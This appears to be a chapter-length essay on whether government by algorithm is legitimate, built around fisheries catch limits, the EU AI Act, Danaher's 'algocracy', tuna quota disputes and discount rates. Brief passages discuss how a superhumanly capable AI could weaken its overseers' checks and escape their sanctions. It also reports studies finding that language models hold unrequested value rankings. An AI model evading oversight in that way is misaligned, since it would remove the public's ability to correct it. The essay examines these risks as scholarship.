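The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using it must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, which directly addresses Elish's worry. In many cases, people affected by a decision can also demand an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed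 them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists.

That list includes deciding who gets public benefits, so it would cover a system like the Dutch one. It also includes some uses in policing, hiring, education and border control, as well as safety equipment in services such as electricity supply. It doesn't include setting catch limits, emissions paths or carbon prices. A neural network that set the cod quota for every boat in the EU would count as an AI system under the Act, but the duty of human oversight wouldn't apply to it.

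Fixed formulas mostly fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI leaves out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The blue whiting rule and the carbon market's reserve are of this type, as was Robodebt's averaging. This exclusion makes some sense for a formula that anyone can check, but Robodebt showed that a simple rule can do a great deal of harm.

Legislators who wanted human oversight of a program that sets quotas would therefore have to write that oversight into fisheries law. They could name the official who may invoke the exceptions clause, guarantee her access to the survey data, and require her to explain publicly each year why she did or didn't invoke the clause.

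## Whether rule by algorithm is legitimate

Even if an official checks a program's catch limits and explains them in public, fishers can still ask what gives the program, or the government that installed it, the right to set those limits. This is a question of legitimacy, which is a decision-maker's right to impose decisions on others and is separate from how good the decisions are.

### Experts and bosses

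In *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones they are. But he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule, and he calls the inference that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

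Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund proposes another test of legitimacy. A justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. The views of people who are, for example, crazy or vicious don't qualify, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope knew God's will, Catholics would not be entitled to govern atheists by Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he knows it. Similarly, fishers who distrust a model of fish stocks may be wrong, but their doubts are reasonable enough to count. In 2019, Norwegian mackerel fishers with such doubts turned out to be right.

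Estlund defended this view against the economist Bryan Caplan on the website Cato Unbound (2006). He argued that even if educated people know more, they might share a bias that nobody has yet thought to check for. Programs trained on similar data could have the same problem. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right. His suspicion is fair, since someone has to decide which views are qualified, and Estlund admits that the boundaries need work.

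But Estlund argues that an equal chance to influence the result isn't enough to justify democracy, because if it were, governments could flip coins and save the cost of elections. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are much better than chance at finding the truth. On his account, a government needs a reasonably good procedure that people with different views can accept, even if a more accurate one exists. A legislature could therefore legitimately adopt a harvest rule after open debate, but a program that took over from the legislature could be illegitimate even if it were more accurate.

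### The threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher extends this argument to machines. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure or make public decisions. The term includes software that only advises officials by selecting and organising what they see.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, begins with an argument for rule by experts that he takes from Estlund, who sets it out in order to reject it:

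1. Some outcomes are better than others, however people reach them, and we should judge public decision-making by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes these are.
3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when an elite of experts has the authority.

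Estlund rejects the third step. Danaher points out that the same reasoning could favour a program instead of an elite. If software predicts fish stocks better than ministers do, anyone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to put it in charge. He thinks governments may adopt such systems for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and lose legitimacy as a result. His own argument has three steps:

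5. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
6. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
7. Therefore, this reliance threatens legitimacy.

The fifth step comes from respect for citizens as moral equals. Danaher says they must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, though not every detail, and that knowing it tends to produce good results isn't enough. A fisher would therefore need to know more than that a program keeps the stock healthy. If she knew that it ignored the size of the fish that inshore boats were catching, she could object.

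The sixth step depends on algorithms being opaque. Companies and governments keep some algorithms secret, and nobody can read the rules that other algorithms have learned from data. Algorithms also interact, so someone who understood one might still not understand the whole system. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is free shelf space. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. He fears that governments could gradually end up in the same position, starting with systems that are easy to follow.

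But the sixth step isn't true of every algorithm. Governments negotiated the blue whiting rule, and the public can follow that rule more easily than ministers' bargaining over mackerel.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that people can't currently see from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. COMPAS, which some American courts use to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes, is an example of the first kind. It is a simple statistical model, but people can't inspect it because its developer claimed it as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider its scores in sentencing, but required warnings about its limitations. A government could avoid this secrecy by refusing to use software it can't publish. Rost thinks that only reasoning beyond human understanding would make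 an AI's authority illegitimate no matter what its designers did.

### Why Danaher doubts the remedies

Danaher doubts that it is practical to stop using these systems, because the technology that collects the data is everywhere and often goes unnoticed. He also thinks stopping could be wrong, because algorithms help electricity grids use renewable power and help tax inspectors find evasion. They might treat people more fairly than biased officials do, although he warns that they can copy the officials' biases. In his view, legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, so a large enough improvement in results could make up for some loss of understanding. If Greece had refused to use Eva at its borders, for example, travellers might have understood the testing better, but more infected people would have got through.

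Another response would be to keep the algorithms and give people back some control. Danaher considers four ways of doing this:

| Proposal | Danaher's main doubt |
|---|---|
| Officials or courts review the algorithm's decisions | They can't review reasoning that nobody can follow, and otherwise they would depend on experts to interpret it |
| Drugs or implants improve people's thinking | Modest improvements would not let anyone follow billions of pieces of data |
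| Citizens use their own devices to record what officials do | Recordings provide evidence but don't explain the algorithm |
| Everyone has an AI assistant or merges with a machine | People would depend on whoever built the assistant and might simply defer to it, while merging is speculative |

He thinks a combination of review and better human thinking might work, but he is pessimistic about getting it in time.

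AI assistants have since become common. A fisher can ask a language model to explain a published harvest rule and calculate how it would affect her quota. This helps when the rule is technical but understandable. If the decision comes from a neural network that nobody can interpret, the assistant's explanation is only a guess and may be wrong.

Danaher's objection to review may also apply too widely. Few citizens could check the calculations behind a bridge or a vaccine approval, yet most people don't think this makes the decisions illegitimate. Danaher replies that relying on experts is a compromise we should overcome if we can, and that algorithms may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This reply supports making government easier to understand, but it less strongly supports calling a particular catch limit illegitimate.

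### Whether opacity is the real problem

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) argues that Danaher's account is too simple, and that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to further wrongs, such as violating the public's rights or failing in obligations to the public. For example, a minister who won't say why she raised the mackerel limit may be hiding a favour to a fleet owner, and she is failing in her duty to answer to voters. A program that sets the limit without explanation has no personal interest in favouring an owner and has made no commitments to voters, so its opacity need not involve either wrong.

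Volkov argues that algorithms don't seem to have these obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply less strongly to them. He concludes only that critics of rule by algorithm need a new argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

The people behind a program have obligations, and an opaque program can help them avoid explaining themselves. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) ask what entitles the people who design and use automated systems to the power they gain. When judges use COMPAS, its developer gains influence over people's liberty that previously belonged to the state. If a ministry bought a program to set catch limits, an engineer might end up deciding how much risk of collapse is acceptable.

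Stone and Mittelstadt examine three ways to justify rule by algorithm. People could consent to it, but they often can't refuse an automated decision or know what they are agreeing to. The people in control could justify it with reasons that citizens of different outlooks can accept, but this leaves many practical questions unanswered. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which the public or its representatives approve the power.

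### The central bank comparison

Democracies already hand some important decisions to unelected experts. Governments are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short run and accept inflation later, so many legislatures have given an independent central bank control of interest rates. Ministers face a similar temptation when they set catch limits.

The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that US agencies could use machine learning within existing constitutional and administrative law, in part because people still have to specify the algorithm's objective. This answers the objection that delegating to a machine must be unlawful, but it doesn't settle whether such delegation is legitimate, because a legislature can lawfully give power to someone who shouldn't have it.

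Rost describes three checks on central banks. They publish the minutes of their meetings, their leaders must answer legislators' questions, and politicians choose who runs them. If one check is weak, the others can still work. Rost also cites Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, who argues that delegation is legitimate only if the agency has a clear and limited mandate, is open about what it does and faces explicit limits on its powers.

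All these checks depend on legislators being able to judge the bank's work. They can compare inflation with the target every month. To judge a catch-limit program, they would need fish surveys that its operator doesn't control, and they would have to wait much longer for results. Rost argues that an AI far more capable than its overseers would weaken all the checks at once. The overseers might not understand its explanations, and they might not know whether it had caused a good result or could escape their sanctions.

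The comparison with central banks therefore supports rules agreed in advance more than it supports giving authority to machines. A legislature still has control if it can change a bank's mandate and replace its leaders, or if it can amend a harvest rule. Some mandates are much harder to change. The European Central Bank's is in a treaty that EU members can amend only unanimously, and an algorithm set up by treaty could be equally hard to remove.

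The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) raises a different objection, that a free society depends on officials who disagree with one another and sometimes resist. An official whose minister orders her to give extra quota to the ruling party's supporters can refuse or tell a journalist, whereas a program would do it as soon as someone changed the settings. A published formula offers some protection, and much more than a secret program, because politicians who want a different result have to change the formula openly, as they did with the EU's carbon reserve.

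### What each arrangement lacks

Researchers who study government often divide legitimacy into three types. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in what their government does. Throughput legitimacy comes from a fair and open process, and output legitimacy from good results. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that algorithms can threaten all three. Applied to catch limits, the division looks like this:

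| Arrangement | Input | Throughput | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Ministers who answer to voters choose the limit each year | Ministers may hide their real reasons for departing from the advice | Poor if ministers ignore good advice |
| Pre-agreed rule | People choose the rule, but later voters inherit it | Good if the rule is public and has regular reviews | Poor if conditions change or fleets ignore the limit |
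| Machine authority | Mostly ends once people have chosen the objective | Poor if people can't understand or appeal decisions | Good only if the machine decides well |

Advice is therefore weakest on output, and a pre-agreed rule becomes weakest on input as the years pass. Machine authority lacks most of the first two types and depends almost entirely on results. Rost, drawing on the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, similarly argues that the European Union's legitimacy becomes fragile when people dispute its results. After a fish stock collapses, a minister can still say that voters chose her government and can remove it, but a machine that had authority only because of its good results would have no other basis for it.

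Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer think no single remedy is enough, and suggest combining legal safeguards, public participation and closer monitoring. Letting fishers help choose a harvest rule would improve its input legitimacy, but wouldn't help if the rule then relied on bad surveys.

### Whether an emergency changes the answer

Results might matter more to legitimacy when many lives are at stake. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, argues that political theorists usually tie legitimacy to democracy or basic rights and overlook a government's ability to keep people safe. A government can usually keep people safe while respecting democracy and basic rights, but in an emergency it may have to choose between them.

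Mittiga's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when severe limits on movement and meeting other people became legitimate. He argues that climate change is an even greater threat, so legitimacy may require a similarly authoritarian response. He finds this unsettling and concludes that governments should act early, before a crisis arises that only authoritarian power can resolve.

A reply published by ZNetwork accepts his terms but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the remedy is more democracy. It argues that Western states have failed to adopt meaningful climate policies because they aren't really democracies. This fits the evidence that fossil fuel companies paid to mislead the public, but if critics can describe any country that fails on climate as not democratic enough, the claim is hard to test.

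The comparison with COVID-19 is also imperfect because a climate emergency could last for generations. Rost recalls that a Roman dictator could hold emergency power for at most six months, and that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days. Modern emergency powers have tended to expand and persist. Authoritarian governments also differ widely in what they do about climate change, so a country could give up its freedoms without becoming safer.

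Mittiga's argument is about governments. To extend it to machines, supporters of machine authority would have to show that a machine could protect people when an elected government with emergency powers could not.

### Authority between states

There is no world electorate to approve catch limits in shared waters or global emissions targets. International rules mostly get their authority from the consent of states instead. Estlund rejects consent as the basis of a government's authority over its citizens because most citizens never consented, but governments do sign treaties.

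Even when governments consent to rule by algorithm, the people it affects may not have. A government may sign without consulting its people, and those who suffer most from a country's emissions may live elsewhere and have had no say.

Consent also limits how much authority states can give a machine. Suppose five countries let a program set the catch limit for blue whiting. If each can leave with a year's notice, governments still have a routine way to escape its decisions, so the arrangement works more like a pre-agreed rule. If nobody can leave, the program has real authority, but people in 2060 will have to obey it because their governments agreed to it in 2026.

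A state that benefits from others' restraint might refuse to join an agreement. Estlund's idea of normative consent could apply here. Suppose someone has given you a lot of help and now asks you to help clean his garage under his direction. If it would be wrong to refuse, Estlund says, you have the same duty to follow his directions as if you had agreed. By the same reasoning, a country that gains from its neighbours' smaller catches might have a duty to keep to a fair agreement it refused to sign. But Estlund adds that this duty would not entitle the garage's owner to force you. The mackerel states also disagree about what a fair agreement would be.

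### What people say they would accept

Public acceptance of a decision-maker doesn't prove that it has the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came to light. They think similar mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people get used to these systems and tend to assume they are objective.

Acceptance still matters in practice, because people are less likely to obey a limit that seems arbitrary. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without an understandable justification look arbitrary even when they are correct.

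The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7% chose to have an AI decide for them, and 8.4% chose to have another person decide. The most popular option, at 49.7%, was to decide themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than people.

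Many respondents therefore seem to share Estlund's view that being better at deciding doesn't give someone the right to decide. They were more open to an AI that applies rules people have already made. A third of respondents preferred this to a longer in-person meeting if it gave a quick answer. The sample doesn't represent the world's population, since everyone in it had internet access, 67% were under 35, and they tended to live in cities.

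A poll of young Americans seems to show much more support for machine authority. Rasmussen surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 for the Heartland Institute, a free-market group, between 31 October and 2 November 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), 41% would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control most policy decisions. Support was 55% among conservatives, 45% among moderates and 28% among liberals.

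The question's wording probably accounts for some of this support. Respondents had to suppose that AI continues to improve, and they could not choose an AI that only helps lawmakers instead of replacing them. Someone who was angry with Congress could say yes for that reason alone. The political scientist Robert Wyllie told the newspaper that the answers reveal more about dissatisfaction with government than about optimism over technology. The two surveys also had different groups of respondents, so the gap between 3.7% and 41% doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

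Consistent with the global survey, *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in the United Kingdom and Japan are open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing democratic decisions to machines.

These opinions can change. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers gave paid tasks to American online workers and told them that either an algorithm or a human manager had chosen their task. Some workers got the better-paid task they wanted, and others didn't. Before and after, the researchers asked the workers whether they would support using an algorithm instead of a person for decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. In total, 1,502 people completed the final survey.

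Workers managed by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on using algorithms in public policy didn't detectably change. Reading expert comments about AI did affect workers' views. As part of the task, some workers rated eight such comments, mostly positive or mostly negative, while others rated comments about fashion. Several days later, those who had read the positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read the negative comments were 8 points less likely. Support for using AI in parole decisions hardly changed.

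If a few comments can shift opinion this much, a poll taken just after an AI success or scandal may be a poor predictor of what people will accept ten years later. Only 15% of the experiment's participants were familiar with ChatGPT at the time, so people may now have firmer views.

### AI in the cabinet

Two governments have given AI systems official titles. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a program called Diella as a minister and said it would oversee public contracts to prevent corruption. The decree appointing his government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and revise laws, and that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026.

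Neither title gives a machine authority. Albania's parliament can still remove Rama, so voters have some control over the person responsible for Diella. Voters in the Emirates don't choose the government that the country's AI system advises, so that government would lack the input legitimacy that elections provide even if the advice were excellent.

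## Who chooses what the algorithm aims at

An AI minister would need somebody to set its objective, even if parliament could dismiss it at any time. An algorithm can find the best way to meet an objective, but nobody can judge what is best until someone has chosen one. In the walleye study, for instance, a neural network beat the simple formulas when the goal was trophy fish but not when the goal was total catch.

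More data and faster computers don't remove this problem, because people who agree on every fact can still want different things. The problem also applies to human experts, but it is most serious when machines have authority, because people could then no longer routinely correct an objective they had chosen badly.

### What a loss in a hundred years is worth today

Poole and Mackworth point out that AI can't settle how much weight to give the future. They add in *Social Impact* that each person may value the future differently. Some of the harm will also fall on people in other places, so someone has to decide how to count their suffering and their loss of habitable land.

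A discount rate is the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits are marked down against present ones. At 4%, a loss of 104 next year counts the same as a loss of 100 now. A loss after *n* years is divided by (1 + rate)ⁿ, so small differences in the rate become large over a century:

| Discount rate | Value today of 1,000 of damage in a hundred years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 370 |
| 1.4% | 249 |
| 2% | 138 |
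| 3% | 52 |
| 4% | 20 |

Suppose a government could prevent that damage by spending 100 today. The spending would be worthwhile at a discount rate of 2% or less, but not at 3% or more. Even with a perfect forecast of the damage, the decision would depend on the discount rate.

Two economists made this choice famous. Nicholas Stern led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006 and called for deep cuts in emissions straight away. William Nordhaus, who built the DICE model, wanted to start slowly and tighten later. Much of their disagreement came from the discount rate, which both of them derived from the same formula:

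discount rate = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. *δ* is the rate at which people's wellbeing counts for less merely because they live later.

Stern thought it wrong to give people less weight because they are born later, so he set *δ* at 0.1%, only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With *η* at 1 and growth at 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. In his 2007 model, Nordhaus set *δ* at 1.5% and *η* at 2. With growth of 2%, that gives a discount rate of 5.5%, but he expected growth to slow, so his rate averaged about 4% over the century.

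Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match what people earn on their investments, because those returns show how they actually weigh the present against the future. If other investments pay 4%, a government could leave future people richer by investing at that rate than by cutting emissions for a return of 1.4%. He also objected that Stern's numbers would justify cutting average consumption from $10,000 to $4,400 for a year to prevent a fall from $130,000 to $129,870 that began two centuries later and lasted forever.

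Stern's defenders reply that investors decide about their own money, and that nobody born in 2126 takes part in today's markets. The government might also spend the returns long before then. When Nordhaus put Stern's values into his own model, the recommended carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold, although he kept the same assumptions about the climate and the cost of cutting emissions.

An algorithm might forecast growth better than either man, and it could certainly measure returns on investment. But the two men disagreed about whether those returns should decide the matter, which is a moral question.

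Surveys of economists have narrowed the range of discount rates without settling on one. Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for a rate, and their answers, published in 2001, averaged about 4%. *Discounting Disentangled*, published by Moritz Drupp and colleagues in 2018, reported a median of 2% among about 200 specialists. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, so the lower figure doesn't prove that economists changed their minds. The specialists' answers ranged from 0% to 10%, but more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

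That is more agreement than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. But at discount rates between 1% and 3%, the present value of the damage in the table ranges from 370 to 52, so the government with 100 to spend still doesn't know whether to spend it. Economists also have no special expertise in how much people owe to future generations.

### A total without shares

The formula for southern bluefin tuna gave a total catch of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, but it doesn't determine who may catch the fish. Indonesia's formal share was 5.78%, though temporary concessions from other members had raised its limit to 1,336 tonnes, about 6.5% of the total at the time. In its *Proposal for the Adjustment of Southern Bluefin Tuna Allocation Percentages* (2025), Indonesia asked for 15%, or at least 3,000 tonnes, and for another 1% to be kept for new members.

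Indonesia based its claim on the law of the sea, which gives coastal states rights over fish in their waters, and on the needs of a developing country. It argued that shares based on past catches reward the countries that fished most heavily long ago. It also had to give up 91.3 tonnes a year for exceeding its quota, while other members left part of theirs uncaught and carried it forward.

At the commission's meeting in Bali in October 2025, Japan acknowledged that the tuna spawn in Indonesian waters. But it said shares should depend mainly on each member's past contribution to managing the stock and on the long negotiations behind the existing percentages, Mongabay reports. Other delegations pointed to Indonesia's record of overfishing and breaking the rules on transferring fish between ships. The members left the shares unchanged, and Indonesia said it would reconsider its participation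 in the commission.

Because the total was about to rise, the other members could have granted the whole request and still caught about 3% more than before, compared with about 15% more under the existing percentages. Either division would have fit the same total and the same target for the stock.

Members held two online workshops on shares before meeting again in Brussels in October 2026. According to CCSBT's *Provisional Agenda* (2026), the existing percentages would apply if members agreed on a total but not on changing the shares. The commission also decides by consensus. Both rules favoured members who were content with their shares, although Indonesia could still threaten to leave.

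Indonesia got 1,670 tonnes a year (7.1% of the total) and may receive up to 1,500 tonnes more from other members' unused quotas, according to Antara News' *Indonesia earns 25-percent increase in southern bluefin tuna quota* (2026). Its ministry credited years of diplomacy and promised to seek more. Catch limits published by CCSBT show that small concessions had already raised Indonesia's share above the 5.8% it held from 2018 to 2020. Members agreed that the last of these concessions would expire in 2026 and set no precedent.

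A formula could have divided the catch too, but Japan and Indonesia would then have argued about how to weight its inputs. Suppose Indonesia's share were a weighted average of 6%, based on past catches, and 100%, based on spawning grounds. A 10% weight on spawning grounds would give Indonesia 15.4%, close to what it asked for, while a 1% weight would give it 6.9%, close to what it got.

The same thing has happened with South Pacific albacore, another tuna. A new management procedure produced a limit of 56,096 tonnes a year, but governments are still negotiating how to share it, according to PINA's *Pacific albacore catch limit set at 56,096 tonnes, but allocation unresolved* (2026). They disagree about how to divide it between countries' own waters and the high seas, where past catches are likely to count for more.

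In August 2026, Japan persuaded Mexico to accept a deal on Pacific bluefin tuna, a month after Mexico had blocked one. Under the new agreement, quotas will be calculated automatically from the state of the stock. But 1% of the western Pacific's quota will also move to the eastern side, where Mexico fishes, at each of two reviews, according to Jiji Press' *Le quota de pêche du thon rouge du Pacifique va augmenter*. That transfer had to be bargained over, because an estimate of the stock can't determine how to divide the quota between the two sides.

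Settling the total by formula is still useful because it removes one of the two things governments argue about. In the Indian Ocean, governments set the 2026 yellowfin tuna limit at 436,867 tonnes although scientists had recommended 421,000, according to the *Statement on the conclusion of the 30th session* by IPNLF, a group that promotes pole-and-line fishing.

### Learning the objective from votes

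Programmers could have a machine learn what people want, rather than choose an objective themselves. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find a rule for sharing money that most people would vote for.

Four people played an investment game together online. In each round, one player received 10 coins, while the other three each received the same smaller amount or, in some groups, 10 as well. Players decided how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. The researchers compared the program's rule with three standard ones. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of his 10 coins and the three poor players put in both of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the standard rules divide it like this:

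| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last rule rewards effort rather than wealth, but it leaves the rich player with 7.5 coins at the end of the round, when he could have kept 10 by contributing nothing. If he stops contributing, the poor players have much less to share.

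As in the flower game, the program practised on neural networks trained to imitate people. These virtual players also voted, and the program kept the changes to its rule that won more votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new groups of people, added those groups' games to the training data and repeated the process.

The program arrived at a variant of the rule based on fractions that gave almost nothing back to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. In the final test, people played ten rounds under the program's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for a last set of paid rounds. The program's rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against the rule based on coins and 54.5% against the rule based on fractions. It also won 63% against people whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid £2 for each vote they attracted.

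Training on data from real people mattered. When the researchers trained a second program on virtual players who only maximised their own earnings, it paid mostly the three poor players. In real groups, the rich player stopped contributing under this rule and everyone ended up worse off. 57% of voters preferred the first program's rule.

The method was least successful when sharing was most contentious. When the poor players had only 2 or 4 coins each, the program's rule got 47% of the votes against the rule based on fractions, and the difference from an even split could be due to chance. The players could also try each rule for ten rounds before they voted, but people can't try out a century of climate policy before choosing it.

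The researchers had also chosen the objective of winning votes. A program that maximised total earnings, or the earnings of the poorest player, might have found a different rule. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majorities may vote for policies that hurt minorities, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. Somebody would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly. If the tuna commission voted by majority, five of its eight members could share out the other three's quotas. Its consensus rule prevents that, but the rule has also let one country block Indonesia's request.

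Researchers could train a network to vote on behalf of people who haven't been born yet, but there would be no record of those people's choices to train it on. The researchers would have to assume how much the people of 2126 would ask of people today, which is what Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about. Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government", and that elected representatives should decide whether to use any rule the method finds.

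### Arrow's theorem

There is also a mathematical limit on combining what people want. Suppose three countries rank three ways of dividing a catch:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Past catches | Coastline | Equal shares |
| Country B | Coastline | Equal shares | Past catches |
| Country C | Equal shares | Past catches | Coastline |

Two of the three prefer division by past catches to division by coastline, two prefer coastline to equal shares, and two prefer equal shares to past catches. Whichever division they adopt, a majority would rather have one of the others. If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

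In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't a peculiarity of majority voting. Suppose a method must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. Arrow showed that no method can do this and also meet three modest conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
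- No single person's ranking always prevails.

A neural network that combines rankings is a method in this sense, so training it on more data can't get around the theorem.

The theorem means that no method works for every possible set of rankings, but methods do work for many real sets. Suppose each country has a favourite total catch and likes other totals less the further they are from it. Majority voting then gives a consistent answer, the middle country's favourite. Shares are harder to agree on, because each country wants more for itself and a majority can always form to take from whoever is left out. So the theorem is a smaller obstacle to agreeing on a total, which formulas already handle, than to agreeing on shares. In the investment game, Koster and colleagues had their virtual players compare many variants of the standard rules in pairs, and found one that no other variant could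 beat in a majority vote.

People could also avoid the theorem by scoring the options instead of ranking them, so that the method could count how strongly they feel. But then someone must decide whether a score of 8 from Japan means the same as an 8 from Indonesia, and both countries would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Leaving the choice open

An algorithm doesn't need a single objective if it only calculates what people would give up under each option. The lockdown program in the epidemic studies produced a range of plans from strict to lax, and tuna scientists gave managers sixteen candidate rules. A climate-economy model could likewise publish its carbon price at discount rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. Ministers would have to pick one, and voters could see which. People often find out what they want only when they see the alternatives, so seeing a range of options may help them choose an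 objective as well as pursue it.

Listing the options works best when one body has to weigh several goals and would otherwise do so without noticing. Someone still decides which results to measure, and an option that does well on something nobody measured may never appear on the list. A list is also less useful when the parties already understand the options and want different ones. Japan and Indonesia, for example, could work out every possible division of 23,647 tonnes on paper and still disagree about which to choose.

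### Values that come with a language model

A language model will recommend a fair division of the tuna even if nobody tells it what "fair" means. The meaning it uses then comes from the text it learned from and from the developer's later training.

Researchers have studied whose values these are. In the 2023 paper *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. They reported that the typical gap between a model and a group was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't close the gap. The same year, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic put questions from international surveys to one of the company's models. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the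 United States and some European and South American countries. Indonesia might reasonably object to having such a model judge its dispute with Japan and Australia.

The evidence on whether models have consistent values is mixed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better. Some rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, a preference nobody had asked it to have. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported the same year that a model's apparent cultural values can shift with the format of the question. A model may therefore answer consistently in one format and differently in another, which makes it hard to say what its values are.

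A model's choices can also reflect values that are missing from its explanations. In both versions of Mayne and colleagues' driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose the option that killed the four men, although its stated reason the first time was a reluctance to take active measures.

Most of these studies tested models that are now old, and their exact results may not hold for the models of late 2026. Developers can change a model's values with every release, so a ministry that relied on a model to judge what is fair could change its fisheries policy just by installing an update. Officials can reduce this risk by choosing the objective themselves and writing it out, for example to maximise the catch over 30 years while keeping the yearly chance of collapse below 1%. This leaves less room for the model's values to affect the policy.

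### When the parties already agree

If everyone involved wants the same thing, the objection is much weaker. Greek officials wanted to find as many infected travellers as they could with a fixed number of tests, and they could give their program that aim without settling any moral dispute. Having people approve each test would not have given them more say over the aim.

All the members of the tuna commission wanted the stock to recover, but they still had to choose a target, which they set at 30% of the unfished level, a date for reaching it and an acceptable level of risk. The marine ecologist Spencer Roberts told Mongabay that leaving a top predator so far below its natural numbers was "a sad conservation goal". Scientists could have tuned the formula to a higher target, with smaller catches in the meantime.

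The formula also excludes anything outside its objective. Longline hooks drown albatrosses and petrels, but none of the procedure's three inputs counts birds. Members have to protect the birds through separate rules, and in October 2026 they decided to make extra measures for high-risk areas voluntary at first.

Countries may stop agreeing on an aim once they have met it. When Pacific bluefin were scarce, countries could agree to protect them and accept cuts. Now that the stock has recovered, they find it harder to agree on who should gain, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *爆量多到困擾！太平洋黑鮪資源強勢復甦 各國同意放寬漁獲25％*. The same may happen with southern bluefin. The commission expects that stock to reach its target by 2028 and plans to review the procedure in 2027. Its members will then have to decide whether to leave more fish in the sea or catch more.
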